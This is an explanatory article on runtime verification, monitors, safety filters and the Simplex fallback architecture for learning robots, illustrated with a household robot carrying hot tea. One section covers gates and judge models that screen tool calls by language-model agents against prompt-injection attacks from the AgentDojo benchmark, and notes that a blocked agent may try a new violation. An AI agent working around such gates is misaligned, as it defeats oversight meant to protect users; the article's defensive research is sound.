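# Runtime verification and safety assurance for learning agents in open-ended environments

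## What does it mean to verify an agent that keeps learning?

Runtime verification means checking a running system against a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Safety assurance is the wider job of gathering enough evidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Both are harder for a learning agent, a program that changes its own behaviour as it gains experience, because it may no longer behave as it did when engineers tested it. They are harder still in an open-ended environment, where the agent meets situations nobody listed in advance.

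The running example from here on is a household robot that carries a hot drink from the kitchen to the living room, has to pass people and perhaps a dog on the way, and improves with practice. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use the same errand in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* to ask what safety should mean in a home.

### How the robot learns

The robot is an agent, meaning that it observes its surroundings and picks actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick them, usually a neural network, and π(a | o) denotes the probability of action a given observation o. A reward is a number that scores what the robot does. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy to raise the expected total reward, which requires exploration, or sometimes trying actions whose results the robot does not yet know.

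Theorists usually describe the surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may follow. A state of the errand might record where the robot is, how full the cup is and where people are standing. If the robot turns sharply with a full cup, the next state might have the tea still in the cup with probability 0.97 and on the floor with probability 0.03. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next.

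Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model as their policy. This is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motions. Developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), most recent VLA models have three to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Most also receive only the current observation, so a dog that walked behind the sofa a second ago is no longer part of the input.

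In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had a two-armed robot practise making espresso on a professional machine. They ran the current policy and labelled each attempt a success if the robot served the coffee within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling it, and a failure otherwise. The reward was −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large penalty, −C, at the end of a failed one. They trained a second network on these results to predict how many steps remained until success, and used its predictions to mark which actions had turned out better than expected. Then they trained a new policy on all the data, including the marks, and could use that policy to start the next round. Practice roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The robot once made drinks for 13 hours straight.

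This reward penalises a spill and a late drink equally, since either makes the attempt a failure, and it also penalises every step. Suppose that carrying the tea fast takes 100 steps and spills it on 2% of trips, while carrying it slowly takes 150 steps and spills it on 0.1%. If the failure penalty C is 1,000, the fast policy scores about −120 on average and the slow one about −151, so learning favours the policy that spills twenty times as often. If C is 10,000, the scores are about −300 and −160, so learning favours the slow policy. That policy still spills once in a thousand trips, and because a reward only ranks behaviours, ruling out spills requires a different kind of statement.

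### Safety and liveness

That statement is a specification, for instance "the robot never spills the drink on a person or an animal". Specifications come in two basic kinds, and computer scientists still use the definitions that Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave in *Defining Liveness*. The paper treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as the set of acceptable sequences.

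A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning, σᵢ, that no continuation β can repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Once the tea is on someone's lap, no later good conduct makes it true that the robot never spilled.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the drink eventually arrives". Here every finite beginning α has at least one continuation that satisfies the property:

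∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

If the robot has stood motionless in the hallway for an hour, it could still deliver the drink, so the property "the drink eventually arrives" is not yet false. The same holds after a day or a year. A finite run can therefore never refute a liveness property, though it can refute a safety property. A finite run can confirm this liveness property, because one delivery is enough, but it can't confirm that the robot never spills a drink, because a spill could still happen on a later trip.

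Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The drink arrives within five minutes" is a safety property because once five minutes have passed without the drink, the violation is final. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the same point with a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes.

Both terms have technical meanings that differ somewhat from their everyday ones. "Serve requests in the order they came" is a safety property, though violating it injures no one, and "the robot eventually puts the hot cup down" is a liveness property that matters a good deal for preventing harm. Most real requirements combine the two. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "carry the tea without spilling until it is delivered" splits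 into "no spill before delivery" and "delivery eventually happens". The second half is needed because a robot that never leaves the kitchen satisfies the first.

### Proof, samples and the run in progress

Given a specification, there are three quite different ways to check a system against it.

Formal verification is a proof that covers every behaviour of a mathematical model. In model checking, its most automatic form, a program works through all possible runs of the model and either confirms that each one satisfies the specification or finds one that does not. For the robot, the model could be the MDP above. Because that MDP includes chance, the proof would typically give an upper bound on the probability of a spill. The result covers every route and every movement of the people in the model, but it applies to the actual living room only as far as the model matches it. A model that assumes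 dry floors supports no conclusion about wet ones. Adding detail to the model also makes verification harder, because the number of states grows explosively.

Engineers can test the real robot without a model by sending it on a few hundred trips and counting the spills. The evidence comes from real conditions, but only from the trips they tried. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) repeats an old warning that testing can often reveal only the presence of failures, not their absence. It also matters what the engineers test. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a system can fail even when a component has excellent scores, because information gets lost or distorted as it passes from sensors through perception and planning to motion.

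Runtime verification, finally, checks a system's current run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study and use of techniques that check whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property, and compares it to "testing forever". The program that does the checking, called the monitor, has access only to the finite part of the run so far. Its task is much easier than a model checker's, because it has to check only whether this run is in the permitted set of state sequences, while a model checker has to establish this for every possible run. A monitor can also work on a system whose internals nobody understands, which describes a VLA model fairly well.

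Runtime verification in this strict sense detects violations without acting on them, so a monitor for "no spills" reports a spill only after the tea is on the carpet. Könighofer and colleagues note that even a mechanism that steps in when the run first starts to break the specification may be too late for a self-learning system. Preventing the spill requires judging an action before the robot takes it. That means predicting what the action will lead to, which again requires a model and raises the question of whether the model is right.

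### Why training first and verifying afterwards fails

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) considers "train-then-verify" unsatisfactory for agents that must keep adapting. In this approach, developers train an agent, verify the finished policy and then deploy it.

Suppose someone has proved that policy π₃, in model M, never spills. The robot practises for another week, and the next round of training produces π₄. The theorem about π₃ is still true, but π₃ no longer controls the robot. One cannot assume that π₄ differs only slightly from π₃. Amin and colleagues started each round of training from the original pre-trained network, not from the latest policy, because they found that this helped to avoid drift. A new policy can also be worse in some respects. When their robot learned to assemble boxes, its output per hour fell after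 the first round before it doubled after the second.

Their method left a pause between rounds when someone could run a check. Later systems shorten that pause. In *SOP* (2026), a fleet of robots streams its experience to a central server and receives updated policies asynchronously while it keeps working. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that share experience across eight tasks to train a single policy, which reaches an average success rate of 95% as the experience accumulates. Training during deployment works, so developers have good reason to keep doing it.

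Redoing the proof after each update may be feasible for small policies, but for networks with billions of parameters, Zheng and colleagues see severe problems with scale and with stating formally what the network should do. A less obvious problem is that a new policy can make the agent's world model, which it uses to predict the results of its actions, unreliable. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery agent that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the agent has hardly ever been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. A proof that the new policy is safe would hold in the world model but not in the actual warehouse.

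Freezing the policy after the proof avoids these problems, and may well be sensible for a robot with one job in one building. But it also gives up the continued learning that halved the failures. If the agent keeps learning, developers have to either verify something that updates don't change, such as a shield that blocks unsafe actions whatever the policy proposes, or find a check fast enough to repeat for every new policy.

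### What makes an environment open-ended

An environment is open-ended when nobody can write down beforehand everything in it that matters to the specification. An MDP can represent uncertainty about known possibilities, such as a person who is equally likely to turn left or right, but it leaves out anything its designer didn't think of, such as a toddler on a scooter.

The surprises affect different parts of the model. An unlisted object, such as a cup with a loose handle, creates a state that the model does not contain. Unlisted people move in ways to which the model assigns the wrong probability, or none. A new task changes the robot's goal and sometimes the specification too. For example, if another request arrives while the robot is still holding the drink, it has to secure the drink first. The dynamics, meaning how the physical world responds to an action, can also change without any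 visible sign, as when a floor is more slippery than expected. The last two examples come from Tsai and colleagues' list of changes the robot should handle without a spill. The list also includes a chair moved into the robot's path, a command to go at an unsafe speed, and a fault that makes the robot fail to detect a person.

Current robots do meet such surprises, and often fail on them. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLA models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. In September 2026, the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen, on chores such as folding towels and making beds (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. That is quick progress, but these figures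 only count finished chores, and the failed trials may or may not have been harmless. Tsai and colleagues call for "open-world safety", which means that a robot keeps to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations even when it cannot do the job. Their two conditions are that faulty parts of the robot must not be able to bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot must still have enough information, time and control to do something safe.

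### Safe when?

The question "Is the robot safe?" can mean three things, and people can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

Verifying an agent that keeps learning can mean checking that it is safe while it learns. A robot that learns purely by trial and error has to spill tea to learn that sharp turns spill it. In the experiments with repeated rounds of practice, Amin and colleagues used a pair of arms on a fixed base, and an expert watched some of the attempts and could take over. Much of the safety of that practice came from the set-up and the expert, and a robot that practises in somebody's living room has a less controlled set-up and less supervision.

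Safety can also mean that an agent behaves safely once it has learned. A heavy penalty for spills tends to produce a policy that seldom spills, but it does not protect people nearby during training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that even after training, an agent may still choose an unsafe action when it is exploiting what it has learned rather than exploring.

Verifying an agent can also mean checking that it stays safe when the world changes. If the family buys a thick rug, a robot that has always moved safely on bare wood can catch a wheel on the edge, even though its policy hasn't changed. Safety during training doesn't ensure this kind of safety. A robot that practices in a simulator can't scald anyone while it learns, but it faces a changed world on its first day in a real home.

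For a robot that keeps learning in use, the first two questions merge because the learning never finishes. The third also leads back to the first, since the rug causes failures and the failures prompt new learning, so the robot starts exploring again, this time with people in the room.

Three research traditions bear on this question, and each began with a different concern. Safe reinforcement learning came from machine learning, where the concern was that an agent might do damage while learning by trial and error. Fault-tolerant control comes from engineers who assume that some component will fail and want the whole machine to keep working when it does; they see a learned policy as another component that might fail. Runtime verification grew out of model checking and has had its own research meeting since 2001. As early as 2008, Leucker and Schallhart expected it to become a major technique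 for adaptive systems, which are hard to analyse before they run because their behaviour depends on their surroundings and changes over time.

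## What can a monitor detect and prevent while an agent runs?

A monitor needs its rule in a form that a program can apply to one observation after another. Take the rule "while holding the drink, never exceed 0.5 m/s". Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not": G means "always", F "eventually" and U "until". Let h stand for "the robot is holding the drink" and f for "the robot is moving faster than 0.5 m/s". The rule is then

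G(h → ¬f)

or, in words, "at every step, if the robot is holding the drink, it is not moving faster than 0.5 m/s".

### From a rule to an automaton

A rule written in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite runs, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) handles this with three verdicts. The monitor reports "violated" if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

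The speed rule can never earn the verdict "satisfied", because the robot might always go too fast on a later trip. A rule about a single trip can. If d stands for "the robot hands over the drink", then ¬f U d means that the robot does not exceed 0.5 m/s until it hands over the drink, and that it does hand it over at some point. Here are both rules on a short run:

| Step | What the robot does | Speed (m/s) | G(h → ¬f) | ¬f U d |
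|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carries the drink | 0.30 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 2 | carries the drink | 0.45 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 3 | carries the drink | 0.40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 4 | hands over the drink | 0 | inconclusive | satisfied |
| 5 | drives back empty-handed | 0.80 | inconclusive | satisfied |
| 6 | carries a second drink | 0.60 | violated | satisfied |

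At step 5 the robot is fast but has no drink, so nothing changes. At step 6 it permanently violates the general rule, but the verdict on the first trip stands. If the only verdicts were "true" and "false", the monitor would have to call the general rule true at step 5, one step before the robot broke it. Leucker and Schallhart consider that misleading. They want a monitor to withhold a final verdict as long as some continuation could change it, and to give one as soon as none can.

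A program can build such a monitor automatically. It translates the rule into an automaton, a finite set of states connected by arrows labeled with observations, which accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy the rule. It builds a second automaton for the runs that violate the rule. In both, it marks as dead ends the states from which no infinite run can be accepted. While the robot drives, the monitor tracks which states each automaton could be in. If only dead ends remain in the first automaton, the verdict is "violated". If only dead ends remain in the second, the verdict is "satisfied". Until then, it is "inconclusive".

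Finally, the program merges the two automata and removes redundant states. For the trip rule, this leaves three states, one per verdict. The monitor starts in "inconclusive" and moves to "violated" if the robot speeds before the handover, or to "satisfied" at the handover. It then stays in that state. Bauer and colleagues work through a rule of the same form from C++ programming: a program must not start a thread before it finishes initialising.

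In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this seems to be rare in practice. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a well-known collection of specification patterns, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. The speed monitor also suits a learning agent because it contains nothing about the policy, so engineers can build it before the robot's first day of practice and keep it through every update.

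### How close was it?

The monitor returns "inconclusive" at both 0.30 m/s and 0.499 m/s, although the robot is much closer to breaking the rule at 0.499 m/s. Signal temporal logic (STL) captures this difference by giving each rule a robustness score, the margin by which the rule holds. Its rules use measured quantities such as speed, and its operators have time windows. *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic* (Jeannin, Chen and colleagues) credits the modern form of the score to Fainekos and Pappas and to Donzé and Maler.

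For "speed below 0.5 m/s", the score at any moment is 0.5 minus the speed. "Always" takes the minimum score over the window, and "eventually" takes the maximum. In the first three steps of the run above, the speeds were 0.30, 0.45 and 0.40 m/s, so the scores were 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10 m/s, and the rule held with a score of 0.05 m/s. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), a positive score means the rule holds, a negative score means it does not, and a score of zero is inconclusive.

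*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) formalised an extension of the score to windows that are still open. For such a window, the monitor reports an interval that contains every score the run could still end with. Suppose the window is ten seconds long and the robot's top speed is 1 m/s. After the three speeds above, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.05, since the minimum can still fall but can't rise. If the next speed is 0.6 m/s, the upper end drops to −0.1. The whole interval is then negative, so a violation is certain even though the window is still open. Engineers can also use the margin as an early warning, for example by having the robot slow down whenever less than 0.1 m/s remains.

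Computing the interval takes longer than computing a plain verdict. In *mstlo*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) timed their monitoring software on a laptop, with windows of about a thousand samples. For a rule of the form "whenever the signal rises above one threshold, it must soon fall below another", a plain verdict took about 0.3 microseconds per sample and the interval took 469 microseconds. For a rule with "until", the interval took 2.7 milliseconds per sample. A controller that sends 100 commands a second has 10 milliseconds for each. At one sample per command, a ten-second window would hold a thousand samples, so even the "until" rule would fit. It would not fit with a window ten times as long, because the time needed to compute the interval for "until" grows with the square of the window length.

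One weakness of the score is that it depends only on the worst moment. A robot that reaches 0.45 m/s once gets the same 0.05 as one that drives at 0.45 m/s all day. If a rule covers both speed and distance from people, taking the minimum also means comparing metres per second with metres, so someone has to decide how to scale one against the other.

### Rules that no finite run can settle

For some rules, such as "every request for a drink is eventually answered", a monitor's verdict is always "inconclusive". No finite run refutes this rule, because the robot could still answer any pending request. No finite run confirms it either, because someone could later make a request that the robot never answers.

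Leucker and Schallhart use Pnueli and Zaks's definition, under which a property is monitorable after a given run if a monitor might still report that the property is violated or satisfied. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are some other properties, though people often assume otherwise. The trip rule, for example, is monitorable but is not a safety property, because it also requires the handover to happen eventually.

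Some rules are monitorable even though a run can satisfy or violate them without any finite part of the run proving it. An example is "the cup stays in the gripper or on a table until someone takes it, or else it stays in the gripper forever". The rule holds if the robot keeps the cup in its gripper forever and fails if the cup stands on a table forever, but no finite part of either run proves the outcome. A monitor is still useful because at any moment a person could take the cup or the robot could drop it, and either event would determine whether the rule holds.

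The simplest way to fix a rule that isn't monitorable is to add a deadline. In a simulated incubator, Thomsen and colleagues monitored the rule that whenever the temperature falls to its minimum, it must recover within 360 seconds. When they simulated someone opening the lid, the temperature stayed low and the monitor reported a violation. Leucker and Schallhart describe another remedy, which replaces the verdict "inconclusive" with "presumably false" while a request is pending and "presumably true" otherwise.

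A monitor can reach a verdict in some cases where the three-valued monitor has none by making assumptions about how the system behaves. The monitor in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) looks for the Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, that makes the observed run most likely. Under a further condition on the run, it reports "true" if the rule holds with probability 1 in that chain and "false" if the probability is 0. If the robot keeps returning to a state from which it sometimes answers requests, then in such a chain it will answer every request with probability 1. The verdict's reliability depends on how accurate the estimated chain is, and a robot that is still learning may not have fixed probabilities at all.

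### Stopping, suppressing and inserting actions

The monitors described so far only report. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what a monitor could prevent if it could also halt a system about to take a forbidden step.

A monitor that can only halt the system has access only to the steps taken so far. It can't allow a forbidden beginning on the chance that later steps will make the run acceptable, because the system might stop right there. It also has to reject every forbidden run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any rule that meets these requirements is a safety property, so halting can enforce only safety properties.

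Halting can't enforce every safety property. For example, if a robot must deliver a drink within five minutes, a monitor can only report a missed deadline, because time keeps passing after the robot stops. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. If the rule counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, halting can enforce it. A property that can be monitored therefore can't always be enforced. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2012) characterises the monitorable and enforceable properties within a single classification.

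Schneider also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step, that it can stop the system, and that the system cannot change the monitor. For a learning robot, the last assumption means that no training update may change the monitor's code or memory. Unlike most software, a robot can be unsafe to stop. Cutting its motors while it carries a full cup at 0.5 m/s may itself cause a spill, so it needs a fallback controller that does something safe instead.

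Halting an agent cannot enforce a liveness property, such as a robot eventually making a delivery, because a stopped robot never delivers anything. A more powerful monitor, called an edit automaton, can suppress an action, delay it, or insert one of its own, which lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton can hold back the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. If the confirmation never arrives, the payment never happens and the rule still holds.

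A monitor can hold back an action only if the action can wait. It can't hold back tea that the robot has already poured, for example. Similarly, it can insert only actions that it can carry out itself. To guarantee that the drink eventually arrives, the monitor would have to be able to deliver drinks, which would make it a second robot controller with all the problems of the first.

### Dangers the sensors do not show

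The speed rule is easy to monitor because the robot can measure its speed. "Never run into the dog" is harder because the dog may be hidden behind the sofa. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) extend the three verdicts to a monitor that has a model of the system but observes only some of the system's events. The monitor reports a violation only when its observations are enough to establish one. This is correct, but the monitor may not report a violation until the robot has hit the dog.

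A risk estimate is more useful. Researchers often compute it with a hidden Markov model (HMM), which consists of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor keeps a probability for every state the system might be in, updates these probabilities with each observation, and uses them to compute a weighted average of the risk across states.

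Suppose there is a 10% chance that the dog is in the hallway, and the camera misses a dog that is there 20% of the time. If the camera reports no dog, the chance that the dog is there anyway is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%. If the robot would hit a dog in the hallway half the time, the risk is about 1.1%. But perhaps we know only that the initial chance is between 5% and 30%. At 30%, the same calculation gives a risk of about 3.9%. An alarm set to go off at a 2% risk would therefore sound if the initial chance were 30%, but not if it were 10%.

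*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives each transition a range of probabilities, and its monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. The paper calls a monitor cautious if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor, the one with the smallest average squared error. The paper's monitor is cautious if the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

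The method learns a range for each transition probability from simulated runs. Each range starts out very wide, say from 0.01 to 0.99. Suppose the simulator then visits a state 90 times and moves to a particular next state on 9 of those visits. If the starting range counts as much as 10 visits, the lower end becomes (10 × 0.01 + 9)/100, or about 0.09, and the upper end becomes (10 × 0.99 + 9)/100, or about 0.19. States that the simulator rarely visits keep wide ranges, so the monitor is most cautious where it has the least data. To avoid collecting more data than necessary, the method looks for runs on which the lowest and highest possible risks are far apart and samples more runs like them.

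The experiments covered a plane that lands while vehicles cross the runway, a robot that tracks another robot, and the board game snakes and ladders. In one of the robot tests, a monitor that used point estimates underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the monitor that used ranges almost always overestimated it. On the small and medium-sized models, the new monitors also missed fewer dangerous runs than the ideal monitor but raised modestly more false alarms. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner did not receive all the relevant variables. Two methods that predicted risk directly from data, without a model of the system, were much less accurate.

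The range-based monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate on a robot model with 2,161 states, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary HMM. On the larger landing models, with more than 10,000 states, every learned monitor's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, and training on the largest model did not finish within 12 hours. A living room with people, furniture and a dog would need far more states, unless engineers can find a much coarser description that still contains what matters.

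The guarantee that the ranges converge to the true probabilities also requires the right list of states, which an open-ended environment does not provide. Skurka and colleagues model the robot and its surroundings together, so the probabilities also depend on the policy. After an update, the robot might take corners faster or pass closer to the sofa, and the old model would no longer be accurate. Unlike the speed monitor, this one has to be learned again, or at least checked, whenever the policy changes. Other monitors check the model itself against what happens.

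### Gates for software agents

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by calling other programs, for instance to send an email or transfer money. Many developers put a gate between the model and its tools. The gate examines each proposed call before it takes effect and then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Ray's example is an assistant with three rules:

- never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list
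- never transfer more than a fixed total per day to any one recipient
- send nothing more after the user withdraws permission

Ray calls a gate sound if the actions it lets through never break the rule, and transparent if it never changes a run that would have followed the rule anyway. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent. The main theorem is that, for a given rule that at least one run satisfies, a gate can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which beginnings of a run are still permitted. For the transfer limit, the gate needs to remember one running total per recipient and day.

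One direction of the proof is simple, because the gate can follow the automaton for the rule and block any call that would lead to a violation. For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run in which every finite beginning could still turn into a permitted run. A transparent gate has to allow each step for that reason, and so it allows the whole forbidden run. This is why such a gate cannot enforce the payment rule from earlier. Once a payment has gone out, nothing can reverse it, and blocking it would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Ray shows that letting the gate replace calls does not change the set of enforceable rules.

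The theorem treats blocking as harmless, which is reasonable for an email but not for a robot in mid-stride. It also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?". In practice, another language model, the judge, has to answer them, and it makes mistakes. Ray describes several systems as mechanisms, including AgentSpec, a rule language for agents by Wang, Poskitt and Sun. The developers of these systems choose a language and a checker and measure how often violations occur, but do not work out which rules a gate could enforce in principle.

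To measure the effect of a judge's errors, Ray had 23 judges score how suspicious 132 short instructions were. The instructions, 97 legitimate tasks and 35 malicious goals, came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Given a random malicious instruction and a random legitimate one, the judges had between a 66% and 86% chance of scoring the malicious one as more suspicious. Ray then set each judge's threshold with a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the share of violations it misses. With a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything. With a limit of 10%, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

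The poor result at 5% is due partly to the small sample, not only to the judges. Each calibration used about half of the 35 malicious instructions, but the method needs at least 19 examples to certify a 5% limit, even for a judge that never errs. A larger sample could have allowed a less drastic threshold. The result at 10% also comes from a small sample, but it can't be explained in the same way.

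Ray also ran an agent with a gate in place, for 949 episodes under each condition. The two gates used judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most of the attacks, but it blocked nearly four in five calls and reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than a quarter. The lighter gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

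In a separate comparison, Ray ran 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 5 only when it was present. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. So a gate can change the rest of the run as well as remove bad actions, since an agent may respond to a blocked call by trying something else. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges, yet need different amounts of blocking to stay safe. This happens when one stops after a blocked call and the other proposes a new violation. Developers therefore can't predict how well a gate will work from records of the agent running without it. They have to run the two together, and may have to repeat this after each update if the agent learns from being blocked.

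## How can a trusted backup keep an untrusted controller safe?

When a gate rejects a moving robot's next command, the robot still needs another one. Runtime assurance is an architecture that checks an untrusted controller while it runs and, when needed, overrides it with a replacement command.

The untrusted controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system works from the aircraft's path and a map of the terrain, so it didn't have to detect that the pilot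 was unconscious.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while those systems ran. Engineers face the same problem with a learning robot, because each round of training changes its controller.

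In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the list but not to change, add or delete items. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct.

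There may be no such check for a steering command. Sha's solution is to check something else, namely whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that the command leads to. For the robot, each step goes like this:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as "speed up".
2. The monitor predicts the state that the robot would be in after this action.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could keep the robot safe from that state onwards.
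4. If it could, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, the fallback controller chooses the action.

The safe set is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the robot safe. If the robot starts in this set, it never leaves. The monitor admits an action only after checking that it leads to another state in the set. If the monitor rejects an action, the fallback takes over and keeps the robot in the set. This proof doesn't depend on the learned policy, so it still holds when training changes the policy.

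The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet, though no controller can prevent the crash.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can handle.

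When a simple backup protects against faults in complex software, Sha wants engineers to verify that those faults cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault on an agreed list. On a household robot, for instance, a large neural network must not be able to take processor time that the backup needs.

The designer also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. If it regains control as soon as the robot is out of danger, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out motors and jolts passengers. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs that avoid this by keeping the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person approving the change.

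### Braking for a chair and for a person

Suppose the robot's fallback controller can do only one thing, which is to brake at 1 m/s² until the robot stands still. The brakes take effect after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, during which the robot continues at its current speed v. It therefore travels 0.1v metres before it starts to slow down and another v²/2 metres before it stops. If a chair stands 0.3 metres ahead, the fallback can prevent a collision as long as

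v²/2 + 0.1v ≤ 0.3

which holds for speeds up to about 0.68 m/s.

At 0.65 m/s, the robot needs 0.276 metres to stop, so it is still in the safe set when it is 0.3 metres from the chair. The policy proposes holding this speed for another 0.1 seconds. That would leave the robot 0.235 metres from the chair, which is less than its stopping distance, so the monitor rejects the action and the fallback applies the brakes. A monitor that checked only the current state would have allowed the action, and the robot would have hit the chair.

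If the obstacle is a person, the gap can shrink from both sides. Suppose the person might walk towards the robot at up to w metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 + v seconds to stop, so the condition becomes

v²/2 + 0.1v + w(0.1 + v) ≤ 0.3

If the person walks at 1 m/s, the robot may go no faster than 0.17 m/s when the person is 0.3 metres away. For a child who might run at 2 m/s, the limit at that distance is about 0.05 m/s. The guarantee also assumes that the person never moves faster than w, which no one can prove.

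A person can walk into a robot that has stopped, so braking alone can't rule out contact. Engineers can settle for a weaker guarantee, such as "the robot is standing still whenever it touches someone", or they can give the fallback more options than braking. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) takes the second approach by simulating several fallback policies in parallel, finding those whose predicted paths stay safe, and then changing the proposed action as little as possible. The method ran on a wheeled rover among pedestrians, but its safety proof assumes a certified backup is available.

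The fallback must also avoid causing other kinds of harm. A steady deceleration of 1 m/s² tilts the surface of the tea by about six degrees, which raises it by 4 millimetres at the front of a cup 8 centimetres wide, and sloshing can raise it further. Slowing down to protect the chair will therefore spill tea if the cup is full to the brim. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements with this problem in mind: first do no harm, then do not interfere with the pilot, then prevent collisions.

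One reason for that order is that pilots can switch the collision avoidance system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do so. To find out what pilots would accept, researchers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then counted an automatic manoeuvre as a nuisance unless it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

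### Adjusting an action instead of replacing it

Full braking is a crude response if the robot only needs to slow down a little. A safety filter changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep the system in the safe set. (For models with finitely many states, a similar component is called a shield.) Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter permits only actions for which

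dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = kh for some positive number k. The condition then limits how fast h can fall, so that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt) and the robot can approach the boundary but not cross it.

At every step, the filter looks for the action u closest to the proposed action u_des:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

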